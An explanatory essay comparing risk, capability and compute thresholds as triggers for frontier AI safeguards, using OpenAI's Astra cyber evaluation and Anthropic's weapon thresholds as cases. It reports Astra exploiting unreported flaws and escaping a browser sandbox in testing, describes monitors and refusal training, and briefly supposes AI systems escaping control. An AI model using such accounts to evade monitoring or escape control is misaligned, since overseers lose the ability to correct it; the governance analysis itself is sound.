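# Risk thresholds and capability thresholds as triggers for AI safeguards

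## What a safeguard trigger is and what it can be based on

A safeguard trigger is a condition set in advance. Once an AI model meets it, somebody must add a safeguard, file a report or halt the work. Companies that build the most capable models, and some of the governments that oversee them, have written rules that use such triggers to require stronger protections. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm, such as limiting who may use a model, monitoring what it does, or protecting its weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy). Developers publish most of their triggers in frontier safety frameworks, their policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the rules in these frameworks as if-then commitments. Debate about the "if" mostly concerns two options, a risk estimate that exceeds a limit and a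 capability that testers find in the model.

### One release decision under two triggers

In August 2026 OpenAI was testing a new model, Astra, and had to decide whether its existing protections were enough. OpenAI's framework has a Critical level for cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws still unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when a person gives it only a general goal.

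OpenAI therefore looked at Astra's performance. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested the model on a hardened browser, where it built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. None of this evidence concerned how many people would use the model for an attack or how much damage they would do.

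Under a risk trigger the company would have had to estimate exactly that. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out the calculation for each route by which an attacker could cause harm:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The analyst works this out for each route, once with the model and once without it, and adds up the differences. The analyst then multiplies the total by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model over the internet while it stays on the developer's servers. It is lower if only vetted customers have access, and can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then remove the protections.

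In an invented example, 1,000 attempts are made each year without the model, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of harm, for a total of $20 million. If the model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total rises to $45 million, of which the model has added $25 million. Releasing the model only to vetted users multiplies the added harm by 0.2, reducing it to $5 million. A risk trigger at $10 million of added harm would therefore apply to the public release but not the restricted one, although the model is the same.

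Existing frameworks already differ in this way. Google DeepMind bases its cyber threshold on uplift, which is how much using the model improves a person's performance at a harmful task, and requires enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI bases its thresholds on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues judge that Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's High level, the one below Critical, describe roughly the same harm, but a model can reach High without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

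### Hazard, capability and risk

A hazard is the potential of a thing to cause harm, however likely that harm is. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A capability is something a model can do, whether or not it could cause harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and could also help terrorists develop toxins.

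Astra's skill at writing exploits is a capability, and the resulting power to break into a hospital's network is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on many factors outside the model, including how many malicious people can access the model, how able and willing they are to cause harm, and how well society has prepared.

A safeguard can reduce the hazard, for example by removing a dangerous ability from a model, or it can reduce only the risk. Most of OpenAI's safeguards for Astra left its dangerous abilities in place and made harm from them less likely. The company trained the model to refuse more forbidden cyber requests (91.5% on its jailbreak tests, against 59% for the previous model), added monitors that can stop a task, and gave a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions first. The risk that remains after such measures is called the residual risk.

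### The four parts of a trigger

Every safeguard trigger consists of a quantity that somebody observes, a limit on that quantity, a person or body who decides whether the model has passed the limit, and a duty that follows if they decide it has.

| Trigger | Quantity observed | Limit | Who decides | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold in the EU AI Act | Operations used in training | 10^25 | The provider counts and notifies the European Commission | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
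| OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Results of tests and expert assessments | Either of two described abilities | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards during development and before release |
| Risk threshold in its usual form | Estimated probability and severity of harm | A probability and severity set beforehand | The company, or a regulator | Add safeguards and estimate again |

The third part gets less attention than it deserves. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, assessed the model against it and judged the result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions about whether its protections are sufficient, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions. A company that makes these decisions can also revise the framework it uses to make them. *OpenAI is rewriting its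 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August, between the first warning about Astra and the final verdict, that OpenAI's framework was under revision. On 1 September, OpenAI still applied the description of Critical it had published in August.

Whoever decides whether a trigger has been met also needs a standard of proof. On 7 August, OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was at the Critical level. On that basis, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. The finding came 25 days later, so waiting for proof would have delayed these safeguards by almost a month, even with the same written threshold.

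### From computation to harm

Triggers differ in how directly they measure the harm they are meant to prevent. The least direct is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model is singled out for scrutiny. A capability threshold is more direct and describes an ability at which added safeguards become necessary. A risk threshold is the most direct because it limits the estimated probability and severity of the harm itself. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and capability a better one, while risk estimates measure the right thing but are still highly unreliable. The more relevant quantities are harder to measure, and most of the disagreement over triggers is about how to trade relevance against ease of measurement.

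Some proposals fall between these rungs. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry association, describes outcome-based thresholds, which Meta had proposed. The developer names intolerable outcomes and the scenarios that lead to them, then tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. Such a threshold is closer to harm than one based on capability alone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from late 2026, suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for shared capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, so it is one step beyond compute but still well short of measuring any particular dangerous ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch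 report, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning.

A red line is a capability or behaviour that a rule treats as unacceptable whatever safeguards are in place. This is its main difference from a capability threshold, since a red line on a capability is just as far from harm and one on behaviour is only slightly closer. Risk thresholds have no exact counterpart. Koessler and colleagues describe schemes with a top tier of risk that is unacceptable under any circumstances, but a company can leave that tier by adding safeguards until the risk estimate falls, whereas a model that crosses a capability red line remains unacceptable until the capability is removed. OpenAI's 2026 proposal comes close to such a red line when it calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people,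 even if the system is perfectly aligned with human intentions. However, the company wants those limits to move as confidence in safety techniques grows, so they could be raised.

### Why compute serves only as a first filter

Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, roughly a thousand chips would take a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. The US executive order of 2023, no longer in force, set a threshold of 10^26, above which companies had to notify the government, report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of safety testing.

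Lawmakers had good reasons to choose training compute. A developer can estimate it cheaply before training starts, and the firm that rents out the chips can confirm it without seeing trade secrets. Small companies are mostly exempt in practice because computation on this scale is expensive. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that laws use compute mainly because it easily, if imperfectly, identifies potentially dangerous systems ahead of time.

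The number of training operations doesn't show what a model has learned, so a small model may have a harmful skill while a larger one has none. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given ability with less computation each year, so models under a fixed limit become more capable over time. Improving a model after training can add as much ability as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, according to 2024 figures that Heim and Koessler cite, while the fine-tuning itself usually takes around 1% of the original computation. A model just under the EU limit could then perform like one above the old US limit. A recital of the EU Act suggests counting the extra operations, but this would hardly change the total.

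Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should be used to select which models get a closer look, and that capability tests or risk assessments should then determine what safeguards those models need. They would allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. This seems right as long as capability tests follow, because otherwise the choice of safeguards depends on compute alone, which is a crude proxy.

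### Triggers and acceptance criteria

A trigger determines when somebody must act, while an acceptance criterion determines whether the risk that remains afterwards is acceptable. OpenAI applied both to Astra in a single post, which said that the model had reached the Critical level and that the new safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later. OpenAI based the first judgment on a written description of abilities and the second on a standard of sufficiency for which the post gave no number.

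Frontier safety frameworks generally call for a capability evaluation before developers apply safeguards, and for an analysis of residual risk or a safety case afterwards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use.

A single risk threshold can both trigger safeguards and test whether they are enough. In the invented example above, the public release would add $25 million of harm against a limit of $10 million, so the developer must act. It restricts access, estimates the harm again at $5 million, and may proceed. A capability threshold can't test safeguards this way, because access limits and monitors don't change the model's abilities, and a second test would give the same result. An earlier Anthropic definition, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, therefore used capability thresholds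 only as triggers. Under that definition, reaching the threshold signals that risk is higher under the existing safeguards and that they need to be upgraded.

Koessler and colleagues count capability thresholds as acceptance criteria, arguing that a project may go ahead if the model is below the threshold, or above it with adequate safeguards. The first condition can be applied using the threshold alone, but the second requires a separate definition of "adequate". The pledge that 16 companies made at Seoul in 2024 to name thresholds of intolerable risk also depends on a definition set elsewhere.

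### False alarms and misses

A trigger can raise a false alarm, requiring safeguards for a model that would have done little harm without them, or it can miss a dangerous model and leave it without safeguards. A low compute limit causes more false alarms, and a high one causes more misses. Capability thresholds produce false alarms when the people setting them consider only whether an ability could lead to disaster and ignore how likely that is. For example, attackers may have no access to the model, or defenders may have caught up. Capability thresholds also produce misses when the danger comes from the setting in which people use a model, because a test of the model alone will not reveal it. A risk threshold in principle accounts for both likelihood and setting, but it errs whenever the risk estimate is wrong.

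Moving the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better measurement can reduce both. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the duty, since a needless notification takes little effort but needless safeguards on a major model are expensive. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, and OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including network defense. Of the two compute rules, the EU's had both the lower limit and the more extensive duties, although one would expect heavier duties to come with higher limits.

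A trigger is more likely to avoid these errors if it is measurable, hard to manipulate and conceptually clear. Measurability depends on how reliably people can establish the quantity, and whether they can do so early enough to act on it. Resistance to manipulation depends on how hard it is to change the reading without changing the danger. Compute does fairly well here, since a developer who trains with less of it will generally get a weaker model, while a risk threshold gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. A trigger is conceptually clear if two people who agree on the facts about a model will also agree on whether it has passed the limit. Even the terms have been unclear, as OpenAI's 2023 framework called its descriptions of capability "risk thresholds". The Critical threshold depends on exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and two experts with the same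 test results could still disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how hardened they have to be.

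## What a risk threshold states

A risk threshold limits the probability that a decision, such as starting a training run or releasing a model, will lead to serious harm. Its general form is:

P(harm of at least severity S within period T because of decision D) ≤ p

Koessler and colleagues cite a limit of this kind from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Here S is the loss of safe flight, T is one flight-hour and p is 10^-9.

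With only one pair of values for S and p, the same limit covers an accident that kills a thousand people and one that kills a million. Many regulators therefore set several pairs. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident with 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. The limit becomes a hundred times stricter each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. A regulator who cared only about expected deaths would make it ten times stricter, so the Dutch rule gives extra weight to large accidents.

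### What the formula leaves open

Anyone choosing a value for S must first decide which harms count. Deaths and economic damage are relatively easy to measure. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* notes that the UK government, in its National Risk Register, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. A threshold can also be defined by a dangerous event, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon, rather than by the deaths that might follow. The probability of such an event is usually easier to estimate, but an acceptable probability is harder to set because the event may not lead to deaths.

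The right value of p depends on how many routes to harm the threshold covers. US regulators set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which was about as strict overall. If a regulator took a limit meant for all AI-enabled attacks and applied it separately to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, the total permitted risk would roughly triple.

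The period works in a similar way, since a limit of 1% over ten years is about ten times as strict as 1% over one year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies' yearly business cycle, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop, and the harm would come too late to count. This is a particular problem for a model whose weights the developer has published, because nobody can withdraw it after the year ends.

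The territory a risk threshold covers is easier to define for a power plant than for an AI model. US nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within 1 mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. AI companies serve customers worldwide, and a cyberattack can hit any connected system, so a threshold for AI may have to cover harm anywhere. A government that counted only harm at home could approve a model that mostly endangers people abroad.

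A risk threshold that counts harm occurring "because of" a model needs a rule about causation. Lawyers use the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without the model. By itself, this test includes too much, since a widely used model contributes a little to many events. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts only harm arising directly from a model's development, deployment or use. This rule would include an attack carried out with the model's help but exclude the losses of workers displaced by AI.

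The but-for test can also be too narrow. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully claim that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at that mine. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every owner liable.

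The limit p can also apply to one model, one developer or all developers together. Suppose each of 20 models has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. Every model meets a limit of 0.1%, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 2% per year. A limit per developer gives a firm with five models one allowance instead of five, but the total allowed risk still grows with the number of firms. Only a limit on all models together caps the total. No single developer can guarantee that such a limit is met, and somebody has to divide the allowance among developers.

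### Marginal risk and total risk

Total risk is the whole probability of a harm, whatever its sources. Marginal risk is the part that a decision adds:

marginal risk = P(harm with the model) − P(harm in the baseline without it)

The baseline is the situation the analyst compares the release with. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, because a limit on total risk would hold the developer responsible for attacks that would happen anyway. They would not use marginal risk for dangers that AI creates, such as a system escaping human control. They also want analysts to state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

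The choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes. In a hypothetical example, a release may add at most 0.5 percentage points to the probability that an attack kills at least 1,000 people within one year. The developer's model is the same in every row.

| Baseline | Probability without the model | Probability with it | Marginal risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.8 points | Fails |
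| Today's AI models | 1.5% | 1.9% | 0.4 points | Passes |
| Today's models plus a rival's new one with weak safeguards | 1.9% | 2.0% | 0.1 points | Passes |

The marginal risk shrinks from row to row because more of the attackers whom the model would help can already get help elsewhere, but the total risk rises. A limit of 1.7% on total risk would rule out the release in all three cases, and in the last case the risk exceeds that limit even without the release.

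A developer's marginal risk may be small only because the world is already dangerous. If two developers each have an independent 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe is 99%. A third, equally reckless developer adds only 0.9 percentage points, so it would stay within a limit of one point. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* compares this argument to excusing a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, which nobody would do just because other laboratories were equally careless.

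### Which baselines developers use

Most mature safety-critical industries judge a system against set criteria and a stable baseline, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). AI developers compare a model with different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. By October 2025, 13 organizations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models.

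Meta's written framework went furthest, placing a model at its critical level only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore each avoid the critical level by pointing to the other's model. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company lower its safeguards if it confirmed that a rival had released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI also had to judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

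Catastrophes are rare, so there is little data for estimating total risk, but analysts can often tell which of two systems is more dangerous. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues for this kind of comparison when a company wants to replace an existing process with AI and cannot establish how well either performs. European transport regulation has a similar principle, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

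In both cases, however, the new system replaces the old one. If each new system is at least as safe as the last, risk stays level or falls. But a new AI model is usually used alongside existing models, including those of rivals, so any risk it brings adds to theirs.

A company might still argue that dropping its protections changes nothing if a rival already offers the same ability without them. Williams and colleagues reply that, for deliberate misuse, this is true only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They think attackers probably would gain from using both, because models have different strengths. Accidents, such as harmful health advice, become more frequent as more people use poorly protected models. The argument is weakest for loss of control. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping control, releasing the second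 nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, and escaped systems might also exchange code.

Anthropic has nevertheless moved away from limiting its own total risk. It describes its earlier policy as a commitment to bring its models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, although the May 2025 version already allowed for weaker safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3, from February 2026, citing "a collective action problem" in which the overall risk depends on several developers and one company cannot control it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research nonprofit GovAI, notes that the company now promises a report every three to six months that assesses both overall and marginal risk. These reports can show readers whether overall risk is rising, but they do not limit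 it.

### The ratchet

A moving baseline is most harmful over a series of releases, because small increases add up. Suppose the limit is again 0.5 percentage points per release, the probability of a catastrophic attack starts at 1% per year, and developers compare each new model with the models already available. If ten models each add 0.4 points, all ten pass, and the probability reaches 5% per year. If the limit had applied to the combined increase since the start, the second model would have exceeded it.

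Each release raises the baseline for the next one, and nothing in the rule lowers it again. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn that each model may appear to add little risk while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They distinguish a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline applied. They recommend that developers specify the baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

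If companies measure themselves against their rivals, the least careful company sets the baseline for all of them. Williams and colleagues think a single defector could lead many others to weaken their safeguards at once, rather than gradually.

The Frontier Model Forum, which includes all six companies whose frameworks refer to competitors, acknowledges this danger and calls it "risk creep". But it also warns that a fixed historical baseline could handicap a developer whose rivals take fewer precautions, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. Analysts can account for those changes by updating their estimate of the risk in a world without AI. The handicap is harder to remove, and Anthropic's retreat suggests that a developer may abandon a voluntary limit because of it. This seems a good reason for a regulator to set one limit for all developers, rather than for letting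 the baseline move.

### The case for a limit on risk

Koessler and colleagues base their argument for risk thresholds on four premises. Safeguards exist to limit harm to society. Risk measures that harm directly. Analysts can express different dangers in the same unit, so a regulator can be equally strict about all of them. A limit fixed beforehand forces a company to act on its risk estimates. If these premises are right, the duty to apply safeguards should begin when risk becomes too high.

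The consequences of a general-purpose technology have no natural boundary. Critics compare AI models to electricity, whose suppliers cannot foresee everything people will do with it and are not responsible for preventing it. Koessler and colleagues answer that courts face the same problem and solve it by restricting which consequences count. They think the case for risk thresholds is strongest where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream developer could be held accountable instead. Restricting the consequences makes a threshold workable, but it also means a model can stay under the limit while doing great harm of a kind the regulator left out.

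The severity of the harm may have no upper bound either. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, points out that if a release has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. A limit on expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, would then forbid every such release. A limit in the form given above avoids this because it caps the probability of harm above S without multiplying that probability by severity.

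The paper's remedy is a principle from British safety regulation that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, this usually means adding safeguards until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so the principle helps only after someone has put a finite value on avoiding the catastrophe.

Whether a risk estimate measures harm directly depends on the kind of probability it uses. In established fields such as nuclear engineering, analysts can often start from how frequently components have failed. An AI developer has no such frequency for a catastrophe that has never happened, and relies mostly on models and expert judgment. An estimate of 0.3% then expresses how strongly one expert expects the harm, and another expert may say 3%. If the limit is 1%, whether the estimated risk exceeds it depends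 on which expert the developer consults.

A risk threshold therefore needs a rule about uncertainty as well as a value for p. The rule could require, for instance, that the upper end of the estimated range stay below the limit. Koessler and colleagues want a larger margin of safety for more consequential and irreversible harms. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative even under uncertainty, so that people know when they are approaching one.

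Whoever writes a capability threshold also has to judge which abilities are likely enough to lead to harm, but usually doesn't state that probability.

Separate capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons may unintentionally allow very different amounts of risk. Measuring both risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, would reveal the difference. But to put deaths and damage on one scale, a regulator must decide how much money a life is worth, and how much future generations and the environment matter. People disagree about this, and existing rules vary widely. According to a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year across industries and jurisdictions.

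Equal strictness may not be the right aim, since a model with large medical benefits could justify more risk than one without them. Maritime regulators have weighed benefits against deaths using company revenue to measure benefit, but revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery. Koessler and colleagues respond that AI companies already make these trade-offs, without stating them, whenever they release a model. That is a convincing reason to make the trade-offs openly, but it gives no reason to expect agreement on them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, from November 2025, found that developers' frameworks still lacked clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk. Koessler and colleagues also concede that using safety resources consistently requires only risk estimates, not a threshold.

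Setting a risk limit before a model is finished makes it harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. This works only if the rest of the formula is fixed too, because if the baseline moves, p can stay at 0.5 points for years while the total permitted risk rises. Capability thresholds also have this advantage. A company that has written one down is equally bound to act on it, and may find a test result harder to explain away than a probability.

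A risk threshold lets a developer comply using any safeguards that bring the estimated risk below the limit, so the regulator need not prescribe measures that might soon be out of date. But the regulator must be able to judge whether the estimate is sound, and may have to produce its own.

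## What a capability threshold states

A developer can apply a capability threshold without estimating how likely an attack is. Most of the difficulty is in wording the description of the ability.

### Anthropic's threshold for known weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in November. It includes a threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, meaning weapons of a known kind. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. The weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

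The actor in this description is a person or group with some scientific training. Anthropic doesn't specify how much money or time these people have, although both affect how far a novice would get. It also gives no baseline for measuring how much the model helps them. An earlier version was more precise. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, in 2025 Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise.

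The task runs from getting the weapon to using it. Suppose a model gives excellent advice on growing a bacterium and useless advice on dispersing it. The model makes the whole task much easier if novices usually fail at growing the bacterium, but barely helps if they usually fail at dispersing it. Testers therefore need to know where attackers usually fail as well as how good the model's advice is.

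Anthropic's threshold requires the model's help to be significant but doesn't define the word. If 2 of 100 novices completed the task without the model and 6 of 100 did with it, the success rate would have tripled but risen by only four percentage points, and readers could disagree about whether that is significant. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' biological thresholds all depend on a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which leaves each developer to judge how much help is too much.

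The severity clause contains two more undefined terms. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples, and declines to adopt any statutory definition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm more exactly, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. "Serious potential" is harder to define because it expresses a probability in words. A weapon that would kill thousands only if the dose, the weather and the timing were all favorable has some potential for catastrophe, and deciding whether that potential is serious requires a small risk estimate, even under a capability threshold.

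### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic describes the actor and the help much more specifically in its threshold for novel weapons, which it revised in May 2026 to better match the danger.

| Element | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with a basic technical background | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs |
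| Task | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Design a new pathogen or chemical, test it, formulate it and spread it |
| Help | "Significantly help" | Replace a world-leading specialist of whom there are few, for example hundreds |
| Compared with | Not specified | A world with only the best AI models of 2023, for example |
| Severity | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Potential for consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

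The main improvement is that the help is described more specifically. Testers have to decide whether the team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of those specialists, rather than how much assistance is significant. Two experts may still disagree, particularly because Anthropic gives the budget and the number of specialists only as examples, but they will be answering the same question.

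The two thresholds also cover different parts of the expected-harm calculation, which multiplies the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm per success. Many people have science degrees, so help for novices matters mainly because it could raise the number of attempts and the share that succeed. Few teams have millions of dollars and the right PhDs, but a new pathogen made by one of them could do far more harm per success. Anthropic treats both cases as serious without calculating expected harm.

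For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a set of protections it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, a continuing search for ways around the classifiers, and security controls. For novel weapons, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of use.

Alongside these promises, Anthropic makes a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry. For known weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using its products or stealing its model weights. This standard limits marginal risk but does not set a numerical threshold. Anthropic expects to meet it but does not guarantee that it will. Capability therefore triggers the developer's duty, but the safeguards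 are judged against a standard of risk.

### One phrase with several meanings

People use "capability threshold" to mean an ability alone, an ability paired with required safeguards, or a red line. Even Koessler and colleagues use it in two ways. Their abstract describes capabilities beyond which a system is "deemed to pose too much risk", but their definition refers to capabilities at which additional safety measures become necessary. A model can reach the second kind of threshold and still be acceptable to release.

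If "capability threshold" refers only to an ability, reporting that a model has crossed one states a fact and requires no action unless someone attaches a duty to it. Most frameworks do. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, the company could deploy a model whose capabilities were far enough below the threshold, or one above it with the required safeguards in place. OpenAI has the same arrangement for its High level, so in both cases crossing the threshold changes the developer's obligations but doesn't forbid the model.

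OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to a red line. The 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt ends once the company has written an adequate standard, whereas a red line applies whatever safeguards are in place. A model at the Critical level can therefore still be released, as Astra was two days after OpenAI found that it had reached that level.

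The terminology in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) added to the confusion. Its tables have a column headed "Risk level", but the entries mostly describe abilities. For instance, a model was at High risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. The description contained no estimate of how often anyone would develop one.

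OpenAI planned to run the same tests on a model before and after adding mitigations. It would deploy the model only if the score after mitigation was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was High or lower. Training a model to refuse could lower this score because the model would give less help in the test, but a vaccine against a pathogen would lower the risk without lowering the score. In 2025, OpenAI separated capability from risk by listing capability thresholds and their associated risks in different columns, and noted that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability.

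### The case for capability triggers

The argument for capability triggers has three premises. The first is that severe misuse requires a capable model. A model that increases neither an attacker's chance of success nor the damage from a successful attack adds little to expected harm. It might lead a few people who overrate it to attempt an attack, but it wouldn't make them more capable. Capability is therefore close to a necessary condition for this kind of harm. It isn't sufficient, but a capability trigger should still miss few dangerous models if the threshold is low enough and the tests are good.

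The second premise is that developers can test a model for a capability before release, before anyone has had a chance to misuse it. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and decides beforehand which scores indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, it can add expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. It tests a version that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may get around refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people keep finding better ways to use a model.

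Such tests rarely show by themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum considers a single biological evaluation unlikely to give a clear answer and recommends judging several kinds of evidence together. A developer can also declare a threshold met before any existing model has the ability. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic did this in November for its automated AI research threshold, based on models it expected to build. The premise still holds in a weaker form, since evidence about what a model can do is usually firmer than evidence about how often people will use it to kill.

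The third premise is that a test result can trigger a duty to build safeguards even when experts disagree about probabilities. Two experts whose risk estimates differ tenfold can still agree that novices with the model completed a laboratory procedure that novices without it could not. Their disagreement will matter again when someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, but by then the developer will already have started building them.

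Developers also have more of the information they need for a capability trigger than for a risk trigger. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence about malicious actors and weak points in society. A developer would need both kinds of information to estimate the full risk. It can test a capability largely with its own knowledge, although it needs outside experts to identify the steps at which attackers fail.

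For deliberate misuse, these premises make a good case for using capability to decide when safeguards must begin. They give much less support to a red line, because the first premise establishes only that dangerous models are capable, and a capable model may still be safe.

### Objections

Critics object that a capability shows what could happen, not how likely it is. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that information alone may not be enough to produce a biological weapon, since an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It concludes that developers should use the threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further risk assessment or more safeguards. A highly capable model can still pose a low risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models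 Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

That result is a problem only if crossing the threshold is supposed to mean that the risk is high. A threshold can also serve as an early warning, which is useful because it comes before the danger. The objection is stronger when crossing the threshold triggers an expensive duty.

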